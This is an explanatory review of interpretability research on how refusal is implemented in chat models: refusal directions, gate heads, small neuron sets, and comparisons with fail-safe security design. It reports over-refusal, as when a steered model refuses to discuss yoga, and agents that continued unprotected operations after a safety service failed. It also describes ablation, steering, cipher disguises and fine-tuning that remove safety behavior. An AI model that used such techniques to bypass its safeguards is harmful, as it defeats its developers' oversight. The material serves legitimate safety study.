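# Should Safe Behavior Be a Language Model's Default or a Localized Exception?

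## Two separate questions: default or exception, localized or diffuse

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to be safe as well as helpful, which includes refusing to help with crimes and admitting ignorance instead of inventing answers. Refusal is the easiest of these behaviors to count, and much of what researchers know about how safe behavior works inside a model comes from studying refusal.

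The same refusal can come from two different arrangements, which differ in the model's *default*, meaning what it does when no specific mechanism intervenes. In the first, the model helps with anything by default and refuses only when a small internal mechanism detects danger and switches refusal on. This kind of refusal is a *gated exception*. In the second, the model holds back by default and answers only when an internal signal, called a *release gate*, switches that caution off.

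Whether safe behavior is a default or an exception doesn't determine how much of the network produces it. A behavior is *localized* if it depends on a few parts of the network and *diffuse* if it depends on many parts, none of which contributes much alone. Assuming that exceptions are localized and defaults are diffuse is a mistake with practical consequences, because both properties affect what the model will do when part of the mechanism fails.

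### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far, the network keeps a long list of numbers, or vector. The vector begins as a representation of the token itself. Each layer then reads it, computes something and adds the result. This running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

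$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the two terms in the bracket are what layer $k$ adds. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Those scores settle whether a reply opens with an apology or with an answer.

The first term comes from *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another. A head might carry information about a dangerous word early in a request to the position where the reply begins. The second term comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. An MLP is made up of simple units called *neurons*, which each produce one number, and it adds a combination of their outputs to the stream.

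A neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for *directions*. A direction is a vector in the same space as the residual stream, and how far the stream extends along it tracks a concept. A *feature* is a direction, or some other pattern in the activations, that both tracks a concept and influences what the model does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, distinguishes heads and neurons, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Whether a behavior is localized therefore depends on the unit being counted, and any claim that it is localized should include that unit. For example, hundreds of neurons may all add to one direction, in which case the behavior is localized if one counts directions but diffuse if one counts neurons.

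Language models are trained in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes chat models as fine-tuned for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for both doesn't in itself determine which one the model defaults to, so refusal need not be an exception added after the model has learned to be helpful.

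### Removing, pushing and retraining

Researchers have three main ways to interfere with a mechanism, and it matters a good deal which of them an experiment used.

*Ablation* overwrites the output of a head or neuron, usually with zero or its average value, or deletes the part of the residual stream that lies along some direction. The researcher then checks whether the behavior survives. *Steering* adds a multiple of a chosen vector $v$ to the stream, changing it from $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Both methods usually act while the model is running and leave its weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. *Fine-tuning* is further training, which changes the weights. When it weakens safe behavior, whether on purpose or as a side effect, it is called a *fine-tuning attack*.

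Steering needs a vector, and the usual recipe for one is the *difference in means*. Take a set $H$ of harmful requests that the model refuses and a set $B$ of harmless requests that it answers. Record the residual stream $h(x)$ for each request $x$ at the same point in the network, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

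If the stream had only two numbers, and averaged (4, 1) on refused requests and (1, 1) on answered ones, then $r$ would be (3, 0). Whatever the two sets share, such as being in English, cancels out. This leaves the *refusal direction*, along with anything else that differed between the sets. The gap between the averages looks the same whether harmful requests push the stream one way or harmless requests push it the other, so we can't tell from $r$ alone which is happening.

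The three interventions support different conclusions. If a behavior disappears under ablation, it depended on the missing part. If it appears under steering, the vector can produce it, though perhaps by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use; Barez and colleagues warn that steering can work through unintended pathways. Fine-tuning tests how easily further training can undo earlier training, which depends on how the weights store the behavior. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) studied storage directly by transplanting weights. In both model families it examined, the refusal behavior that transferred came mostly from MLP weights, with a concentration in the middle of the network. This unevenness could plausibly explain why small updates can change safety behavior so much. The paper distinguishes where the network stores refusal from how it computes refusal, which these results do not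 yet explain.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

An experiment showing that a component "matters" for refusal could mean that refusal fails without the component or that the component can cause refusal, and neither implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how to test each by copying internal activations from one run of a model into another. Copying from a run that lacks the behavior into a run that has it shows which activations are *necessary* to maintain the behavior. Copying in the opposite direction shows which are *sufficient* to restore it.

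They illustrate this with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but when both are missing, restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the output needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, but removing just one has no effect. A researcher who only removes parts one at a time will therefore miss every part of an either-or mechanism.

Real networks contain such mechanisms. In one much-studied circuit for choosing a name to complete a sentence, ablating the heads that normally supply the name leads other heads to supply it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 70 percent of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this effect to find backup components by removing the main circuit first, then checking which previously unimportant components have become important. On this view, a component's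 importance depends on which other components remain.

This standard of proof is therefore hard to meet in full. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers find are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior. When Arditi and colleagues call a single refusal direction necessary and sufficient, they mean that ablating it stops refusals of harmful requests and that adding it produces refusals of harmless ones. These results are strong, but as the survey points out, they do not rule out other, unidentified structures that also contribute to refusal.

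### The four combinations

The first question is what the model does when the mechanism is inactive, and the second is how concentrated the mechanism is. Each question has two rough answers, and either answer to one can go with either answer to the other.

| | Localized mechanism | Diffuse mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Caution is a gated exception** (silence means the model complies) | One strong alarm triggers refusal. Losing it makes the model comply with harmful requests. | Many weak alarms add up to refusal. Losing one changes little; losing most makes the model comply. |
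| **Caution is the default** (silence means the model refuses) | One strong release signal permits an answer. Losing it causes refusals of harmless requests; forging it gets harmful requests answered. | Many weak release signals add up to permission. Losing or forging one changes little. |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, is a real example of the lower row. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model declines to answer by default unless it recognizes the subject of the question.

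Redundant and diffuse are different properties. A behavior is redundant if several mechanisms can each produce it without the others, and diffuse if no part can produce it alone.

### A toy example

As an illustration, suppose a model refuses a request when a constant plus the sum of its internal signals is above zero, and answers otherwise. The constant represents the default.

Suppose the constant is -2 and a single alarm signal adds +5 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The model answers harmless requests, which total -2, and refuses harmful ones, which total +3. Removing the signal lowers the total for harmful requests to -2, so the model complies with them too. Harmless requests still total -2, so people who use the model for ordinary purposes wouldn't notice the loss.

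*Ten alarms.* Suppose the constant stays at -2 but ten signals of +0.5 each replace the single signal. Harmful requests still total +3. Removing one signal leaves +2.5, and the model keeps refusing until the sixth removal brings the total to zero. Removing all ten gives -2, and the model complies. Spreading the alarm across ten signals protects the model against small losses but not large ones. It also makes the mechanism harder to find, because ablating the signals one at a time would suggest that none of them does anything.

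*A release gate.* Now the constant is +3, and one signal is -5 on harmless requests and 0 on harmful ones. The totals are again +3 for harmful requests and -2 for harmless ones. Removing the signal leaves harmless requests at +3, so the model refuses them. This *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, makes the model useless but not dangerous. However, anyone who can forge the release signal on a harmful request brings its total to -2 and gets an answer. Splitting the release into ten signals of -0.5 would help, because a forger would need six of them.

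Steering any of these models with a push of -4 moves harmful requests from +3 to -1, so every model complies. The push works because it exceeds the refusal margin of 3, regardless of the constant's sign or the number of signals. Fine-tuning can also change the constant itself, and a cautious default doesn't protect against that. If training lowers the release-gate model's constant from +3 to -1, the model answers harmful requests even though its release signal is intact and nobody has forged it.

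The model with a constant of -2 could also have two separate, redundant alarms of +5 each. Harmful requests would then total 8, and an attack that removes either alarm would fail because the total would still be 3. A push of -4 would also fail, but only because the second alarm raises the total. An attack that silences both alarms would still bring the total to -2, so the benefit depends on the alarms being independent.

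The toy also shows why the two designs are hard to tell apart by measurement. The one-alarm model and the release-gate model give identical totals on every request that their signals classify correctly. The difference in means is 5 for both, and steering affects both alike. Ablation that replaces the signal with its average also fails to separate them. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the averages are +2.5 and -2.5, and both models end up at 0.5. Only setting the signal to zero tells them apart, and that works because zero means silence in the toy by definition. In a real network, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, an activation of zero has no special meaning. What a model does when the mechanism is silent is therefore a clear question in principle but hard to test, because researchers need an independent reason to treat a particular state as silent.

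The additive form is less artificial than one might expect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They varied the strength of a central signal and measured how much each of 81 downstream directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a constant plus a slope times the signal. Most of the slopes were negative, which means that those directions were already offsetting the central signal before it was ablated, and ablation only removed that offset. The linear relationship held only within the signal's natural range, and the task was judging facts, so the result does not show that refusal is additive in this way. It does give a second reason for care with ablation. Setting a signal to zero and setting it to its average are two strengths on the same scale, and researchers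 who do either have usually not checked which strength they applied.

### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security has had a version of this debate. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing systems that control access to data. One of them, which it credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is *fail-safe defaults*: "the default situation is lack of access," and the system identifies the conditions that permit it. The alternative is to allow access by default and identify the cases to exclude. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency.

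Saltzer and Schroeder give two arguments. The first is that any large system will contain cases nobody thought about, and a default of refusal covers them. The two models in the toy example otherwise looked the same, but they behave differently on a harmful request so unfamiliar that it triggers no signal. The one-alarm model answers it at -2, and the release-gate model refuses it at +3. The drawback is that the release-gate model also refuses unfamiliar requests that are harmless.

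Their other argument concerns detection. When a mechanism for granting permission is faulty, it tends to refuse people who should have access, and they complain. A faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The toy models behave this way when they lose their signals. The argument applies fairly well to language models, but a company that hears complaints about over-refusal will want to train it away. Training that lowers the constant would stop the complaints by removing the cautious default that produced them.

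Engineers draw the same contrast between *fail-open* systems, which permit an action when part of their protection fails, and *fail-closed* systems, which still refuse it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) apply these terms to refusal and argue that current models fail open. These models may contain several features related to refusal, but in the four models they tested, suppressing one direction was enough to make attacks succeed far more often, so having several features does not guarantee working redundancy.

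Coalson and Hong's remedy is to train several independent mechanisms for refusal, which is a different idea from Saltzer and Schroeder's. In the toy example, Coalson and Hong would add a second alarm, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder would change the sign of the constant. A model with two alarms and a constant of -2 fails closed when one alarm breaks and fails open when both do. *Towards a Periodic Table of Computer System Design Principles* (Arulraj, 2025) distinguishes the two ideas for computer systems generally, listing "conservative defaults" under security and "fault tolerance" under reliability. The distinction is also useful for language models, since a design can have either property without the other.

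Two more of the 1975 principles bear on how concentrated a mechanism should be, and they favor different designs. *Economy of mechanism* favors a localized mechanism, because protection should be small and simple enough for somebody to inspect, since ordinary use will not reveal its flaws. *Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys where one might do, so that no single accident or deception can defeat the protection, which favors several release signals over one. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings, not as absolute rules.

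Failing open is also a problem for the systems that people build around models. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, in settings where a protection service stopped working. Many agents carried on without protection. Security declined in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported that it had failed, and in 48 of 142 runs when it reported its state as unknown. The pattern varied between models. In 68 runs, a signature-verification tool gave agents a valid negative result, but nothing in the system made stopping the default, and the agents went ahead with unprotected operations.

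## Refusal in standard chat models

In the open chat models that researchers have studied most closely, refusal is a gated exception. How localized the mechanism is depends on which unit researchers count and on whether they measure a score inside the model or the model's replies.

### One direction in 13 models

The evidence that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal goes back to 2024, when Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At many points in each network, they computed the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then picked the direction that worked best on separate validation requests. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing 100 new harmful requests. Adding it led Gemma 7B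 to refuse to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

With the direction removed, the models complied, so compliance was their default. They also kept nearly all their other abilities. On tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, scores stayed within the margin of error for all but two models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. This may be because some of its questions come close to topics that models refuse. The one-alarm model in the toy example fails in much the same way, losing its protection while staying useful for everything else.

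Llama-2 7B, however, could apparently refuse in some way that didn't need the direction. With the direction removed, its attack success rate was 79.9 percent when it ran with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), but 22.6 percent with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B, whose rate with the direction removed was 79.2 percent with the prompt and 74.8 percent without it.

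Arditi and colleagues also left open what the direction represents, which could be refusal itself or something like harm or danger. Removing it might therefore stop a model from recognizing danger, or the model might still recognize danger but no longer refuse.

A single direction can also have many sources. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* examined which attention and MLP components could reproduce the effect of steering along the refusal direction in four open models. Retaining 88 to 101 percent of the effect required 28 to 48 percent of the components upstream of the steering point. Attention supplied most of the signal that separated harmful from harmless content, while the MLPs' contributions were more spread out and sometimes worked against refusal. The paper calls this mechanism sparse, which is fair compared with the whole network, but a mechanism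 that involves so many components could also be called fairly diffuse.

### Detection, gate and amplifiers

If attention carries most of the signal, the next question is which heads carry it and in what order. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traced a path with three stages, using ordinary harmful requests and questions about Chinese politics, which some models refuse or deflect. Political censorship allows close comparisons, although it isn't what most people mean by safety. For example, a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 can be paired with the same question about the Berlin Wall. Because only the subject changes, a difference in the model's activations probably comes from the subject.

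The first stage is *detection*. By the middle of the network, the activations distinguish sensitive topics from ordinary ones. In an earlier study of four models, Frank trained simple classifiers on the activations, and they were 94 to 99 percent accurate on categories of topic absent from their training data. All four models detected sensitive topics, but detection did not determine how they responded. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 percent of its replies, whereas GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88 percent.

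The next component is the *gate*, an attention head that picks up the detected content and passes on a signal. In Qwen3-8B, it sits just after the point where the detection signal forms. It attends to the sensitive word in a sensitive question, but to punctuation in the matched question.

Later heads, the *amplifiers*, strengthen the push toward refusal. They attend mostly to formatting and position, so they seem to get their information about the topic from the output of earlier components.

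The gate is easy to miss with one common way of finding important heads, which is to measure how much each head's output directly raises the scores of refusal words. By that measure, the gate in Qwen3-8B contributes less than 1 percent and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads, because most of its influence is through other heads.

Frank therefore swapped activations between the paired questions. Let $\ell(s)$ be how unlikely the model finds an ordinary answer after the sensitive question $s$, and let $\ell(c)$ be how unlikely it finds the same answer after the control question $c$. The gap between them is $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$. For a head $h$,

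$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{G}$$

where $h \leftarrow c$ means that the head's activation comes from the control question. Suppose that $\ell(s)$ is 5 and $\ell(c)$ is 3, and that swapping in the control activation lowers $\ell(s)$ to 4.9. The head then accounts for 0.1 of a gap of 2, so its necessity is 5 percent.

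The gate in Qwen3-8B had a necessity of 1.13 percent and a sufficiency of 0.34 percent. These effects are small but unlikely to be noise, since their combined score was about 70 times the average under random sign changes, and none of 10,000 random draws matched it. The gate was the strongest of the ten heads that went through the swapping test, but one of the other 1,142 heads could be stronger.

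Removing the gate weakened five of the six later heads that Frank checked in Qwen3-8B. The equivalent test weakened three of five in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and two of three in Google's Gemma-2-2B. In a small control experiment on Qwen, removing the gate weakened later heads by an average of 10.5 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for removing randomly chosen heads at a similar depth. These results support the order of the stages, but the MLPs also matter, making up about 23 percent of the direct contribution on a varied set of questions and about 61 percent on questions about a single topic.

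### Removing the gate from a working model

In these results, a "necessary" head is one that part of an internal score depends on, and the model may still refuse without it. Frank tested refusal directly in Phi-4-mini by removing different groups of heads and having people judge the replies to harmful requests without knowing which heads were missing.

| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
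|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Removing the gate made almost no difference, but removing ten heads across several layers eliminated most refusals. Oddly, removing 26 heads reduced refusals less than removing ten. This may be because the larger group included some of the heads Frank found that counteract refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, even removing whole groups of heads lowered refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to an automated count.

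Another experiment suggests why the gate in Phi-4-mini matters so little by itself. Frank disguised 120 requests with a cipher, which cut the detection signal by 88 percent. The model refused none of them and mostly treated them as puzzles to decode. When Frank copied in the gate's activation from the undisguised version of each request, the model refused 58 of the 120 disguised requests, again by an automated count. Restoring the gate's activation therefore often brought refusal back, even though removing the gate rarely stopped the model from refusing.

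Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates would produce this pattern when either of two signals is enough. On a plainly worded request, several signals are present, and the model can lose one and still refuse. On a disguised request, nearly all of them are weak, and restoring a strong one can be enough to make the model refuse. If that is right, Phi-4-mini has some redundancy, but one disguise can defeat all of it because the signals depend on the same early detection. If that detection doesn't trigger refusal, the model helps by default.

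The Qwen results warrant more caution. An automated count found that Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 political questions, while two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals. The evidence for a gate in Qwen3-8B therefore mostly concerns the model's tendency to move away from the ordinary answer, whether or not it then refused.

Experiments on other models also find that single heads have little effect. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replaced the output of one head at a time in a Llama model with that head's output on a similar request the model had answered. The best heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. None of the 15 heads tested reversed any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests. Steering a single layer, however, lowered over-refusal from 55 percent to about 18 percent.

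### Gates in larger models

Frank studied 12 models from six laboratories, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, but ran the full analysis only on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. A quicker screen of the other nine found candidate heads in each but did not test whether later heads depend on those candidates.

In each of four pairs of models from the same generation, interfering with the most influential head had a smaller effect in the larger model. The effect fell about 8-fold from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, 17-fold from Phi-4-mini to Phi-4, and 57-fold from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B, but only 1.3-fold from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B.

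The swapping test held up better than the interference test. The leading candidate's necessity fell from 2.4 to 1.3 percent between the two Qwen2.5 models and rose from 1.1 to 3.2 percent between the two Qwen3 models. Part of the contrast between the tests may come from their units, since the interference test measures a raw change and the swapping test a share of the gap. Even so, a researcher who interfered with heads one at a time in the 72-billion-parameter model would find almost no effect and might conclude that the model had no gate.

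The signals in the ten-alarm version of the toy example are just as hard to find one at a time. Large models plausibly use groups of heads where small ones use single heads, but the removal experiments on actual replies covered only two small models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The screens also don't distinguish a large model that spreads its gate across many heads from one that gates refusal some other way, and in some models refusal can't be removed at any single point.

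### Fifty neurons

Researchers have also asked how concentrated safety behavior is among neurons, and their estimates of how many neurons matter have fallen sharply. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models before and after preference training, a form of post-training that teaches a model which of two replies people prefer. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from the later version into the earlier one recovered more than 90 percent of the safety gained from this training. Those neurons made up 2.9 to 5.7 percent of the total, depending on the model, and copying random sets of the same size recovered significantly less.

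Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, got the number down to about 50 in one model, Qwen3-4B. Their method starts from the first word of the reply, since refusals and answers tend to open differently. They define a refusal gap,

$$F = \bar{z}_{\text{refuse}} - \bar{z}_{\text{comply}}$$

which is the average score of words such as "Sorry" minus the average score of words such as "Sure". If $F$ is positive, the model is likely to refuse. The sign of $F$ predicted the actual reply on 94 to 100 percent of harmful prompts in three model families.

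The researchers then run each prompt twice, once as written and once in an altered form that disrupts the model's recognition of dangerous words. Each neuron gets a score,

$$I_n = c_n \times (\tilde{a}_n - a_n)$$

Here $a_n$ and $\tilde{a}_n$ are the neuron's activations on the original and altered prompts, and $c_n$ is how strongly its output raises or lowers the gap. A neuron with a $c_n$ of 0.5 whose activation falls from 6 to 2 lowers the gap by 2. A neuron scores zero if its activation doesn't change or if its output doesn't affect the gap.

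The top 50 neurons were 0.014 percent of the 350,208 in Qwen3-4B, and most were near the end of the network. Ablating them cut the refusal gap by 64 percent on the 16 prompts used to identify them and by 57 percent on 200 new ones. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2 percent. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones produced refusals in all six cases tested. These neurons were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for the refusal gap.

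### A localized template without a localized decision

Liu and colleagues ablated the 50 neurons and ran 520 harmful prompts. The format of the reply changed on 80 percent of them, but only three replies counted as harmful compliance, and all three still contained disclaimers. The most common change, on 296 prompts, was from a stock refusal to a warning. For example, instead of opening by saying that it was unable to assist, the model said that hacking was illegal and described the penalties, but it still declined to help.

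The neurons seem to control a template for refusing, but the decision not to help remains when they are ablated. The warnings persisted even after 500 neurons were ablated. Liu and colleagues suggest that the warnings come from pretraining and pass through attention and the residual stream, so a search for MLP neurons would miss them.

The count of three harmful answers is probably too low. Another 96 replies were unclear, and some of these began an article or story on the requested topic before turning away from it. If all 96 counted as failures, the total would be 99 of 520, or 19 percent. In the paper's smaller test on the identification prompts, ablating the same 50 neurons made the model comply with 12 of 14 prompts it had refused. That test used short replies and sorted them only into refusal and compliance, so it may have counted warnings as compliance; otherwise the two results are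 hard to reconcile.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) used a different method to separate wording from refusal in another model, Gemma-2-9B. Ablating features late in the network that were associated with dangerous content turned first-person refusals into impersonal warnings, such as a statement that a substance is highly toxic. The late features therefore affected how the model phrased its refusal as well as whether it refused.

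Timing may explain part of this. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Adding the model's harm-detection direction once, fairly early in the network, raised the score of refusal words, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. Adding the direction again for every new token recovered about 65 percent of refusal. In that model, refusal builds up over a reply, so a measure based on the first word would capture only the start of it.

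Neurons earlier in the network may be more directly involved in the decision to refuse. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found single mid-layer neurons that gate refusal in seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models. In the Qwen3 models whose base versions they could check, the same neurons already separated harmful from harmless prompts before post-training. One of the seven models was Qwen3-4B, which also has the 50 late template neurons. The two findings are compatible if the earlier neuron affects whether the model objects and the later ones affect how it phrases the objection. However, the intervention on the single neurons was closer to steering than to ablation, so it shows that one neuron can override refusal but doesn't establish that refusal normally depends on one neuron.

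### Does opposition to pretraining explain the switch?

Refusal might have become a switch because of what post-training had to overcome. Liu and colleagues applied perturbation probing to eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B: safety, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the choice between English and Chinese, factual recall, step-by-step reasoning, arithmetic, tool use and code writing. The method found 50 high-scoring neurons for each behavior. Ablating them cut the relevant gap by 64 percent for safety and 80 percent for sycophancy, but had no effect on the other six behaviors.

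Their explanation is that safety and sycophancy are the two cases in which post-training opposed a tendency from pretraining. A pretrained model tends to go along with whatever request or claim is in its prompt. Post-training adds a counter-signal through a small set of neurons, and without them the old tendency returns. They call this an *opposition circuit* and contrast it with a *routing circuit*, in which attention distributes a behavior that post-training left alone or reinforced. Their main example of a routing circuit was language choice. Ablating 200 neurons never made the model answer in Chinese, but adding a single direction to the residual stream switched the language on 99 percent of 580 prompts. Language choice is therefore diffuse when measured by neurons, even though one direction can control it. The switch worked in only 3 of 19 models, so routing circuits don't reliably have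 a single direction that controls the behavior.

The explanation has some support. In SmolLM3-3B, a small model from another family, ablating the neurons associated with code made the model write more code, as one would expect if post-training had added them to suppress an older habit. Other evidence suggests that refusal is largely new at post-training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The study compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. By the end of pretraining, the directions that represent moral content had a similarity of 0.999 to their final form. The pretrained model's nearest equivalent of the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the final one, about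 twice the level expected by chance, and this did not grow over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints that the study examined.

This fits with the finding that the neurons predate post-training. A model can learn to recognize harm during pretraining and learn to connect that recognition to refusal later, which is also how Kazemi and colleagues interpret their result.

But a behavior can be new without opposing an older one, and the eight behaviors don't separate these two properties well. Post-training worked directly on both safety and sycophancy, while most of the others came from pretraining. Perhaps any behavior that a model learns late and quickly comes to depend on a few neurons, whether or not it opposes anything. Tool use could help test this, since models learn much of it in post-training, but Liu and colleagues classify it inconsistently. Their table lists it as a behavior that post-training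 did not oppose, while their text describes it as one that opposes pretraining but runs through attention. If the text is right, opposition isn't enough to produce a switch made of neurons.

They accept this and add a second condition, that the opposition must also be concentrated in the MLPs. That condition makes the theory fit, but it assumes the concentration that needed explaining. A model that helps by default needs some signal to make it refuse, but this doesn't imply that 50 neurons should carry the signal instead of 50,000.

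The base model's behavior is also a problem for the theory. Liu and colleagues measured a refusal gap of about +4 in Qwen2.5-7B before post-training and about +16 afterward. The positive gap before post-training means the model already leaned slightly toward refusing harmful requests, which they attribute to filtered pretraining data. In that model, post-training looks more like amplifying a weak tendency than reversing an opposite one.

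Studies disagree about where in the weights the change happened. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training, every weight change above their threshold was in attention, and none overlapped with the 50 neurons they had identified. They infer that post-training redirected signals through existing neurons. The transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* pointed instead to MLP weights in the middle of the network. Both findings could be true, because many MLP changes below the threshold could together have a large effect on behavior. The experiments also used different models, so they don't show whether the two methods would find the same changes in the same model.

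### Differences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The 50-neuron result comes from one Qwen model, and the effect varies across models. In the cross-family comparison, the same kind of ablation cut the refusal gap by 61 percent in Qwen3-4B and by 39 percent in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. It had no effect in Gemma-2-9B or Gemma-4. Liu and colleagues attribute the Gemma-2 result to an extra rescaling step after each component. They also found signs that Gemma-2's earlier neurons carry a safety signal, which attention cancels before it reaches the output.

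They summarize these differences with a ratio that compares the last layer's MLP contribution to the refusal gap with what the residual stream already carries into that layer. A high ratio means the model is still computing much of its refusal at the end, where ablation can disrupt it. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81 percent of the variation in how well ablation worked. But it is a rough guide for any one model. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B had ratios of 0.62 and 0.20, yet both lost 39 percent.

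Model size didn't determine the ratio in the Qwen family. Among five models it ranged from 0.23 to 1.06, and both extremes came from the Qwen2.5 generation. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences more to the training recipe than to the number of parameters. If they are right, developers' training choices influence how concentrated a behavior becomes, even when they don't intend it.

Refusal in Llama looks more diffuse than it is, partly because of the search method. Integrated gradients, an older technique that estimates how much each neuron affects the output, found 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B whose ablation cut the refusal gap by 49 percent, compared with 34 percent for perturbation probing in the same test. Attention may also matter more in this family. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on Llama-2 in which removing one attention head raised the attack success rate from 4 to 64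 percent. A model can therefore look robust when neurons are removed and still depend heavily on a single attention head.

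## Models in which refusal has no single point of removal

Some models have continued to refuse after researchers removed the best refusal direction they could find. The removal may have failed because of limits in the method, so it does not establish that refusal in those models is spread across the network. Even if many parts of the network contribute to refusal, it can still depend on one signal, so being spread out would not by itself make it robust.

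### GPT-OSS-20B and the coherence filter

GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson estimated three refusal directions in the model and removed them one at a time, testing on requests not used in the estimates. Removing the direction estimated at the end of the prompt turned 4 percent of refusals into coherent compliance, and removing the one estimated at the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing the third, averaged over the reasoning, suppressed refusal in 88 percent of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

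Those 88 percent don't count because the study used a *coherence filter*, which excludes replies too garbled to be answers. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't report the filter's threshold or the number of requests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which concerns a different problem, uses a filter with explicit thresholds. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

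Without a filter like this, counting refusals doesn't distinguish an edit that removes refusal from one that makes the model incoherent. Suppose an edit leaves a model refusing 10 of 100 harmful requests, answering 5 and producing incoherent text for the other 85. Counting refusals would suggest that the edit was 90 percent effective, although the model gave only five harmful answers. The distinction also matters in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which found no ablation that removed refusal and left the model coherent.

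The filter also limits what we can conclude from the third direction. Removing it damaged much else in the model, and a garbled reply is neither a refusal nor an answer, so the result doesn't show that refusal would survive a cleaner removal.

The 4 percent result is better evidence, but it has more than one explanation. A direction can fail because of the examples used to estimate it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated eleven directions in a Gemma model, each from a single kind of refusal, and all eleven were nearly useless when ablated, with average success below 15 percent. Directions estimated from varied sources averaged 60 to 66 percent on the same model. In another model, the success of one recipe ranged from 17 to 64 percent depending on the random seed. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the end-of-prompt direction from a varied set of requests, which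 makes narrow examples a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out an unlucky draw.

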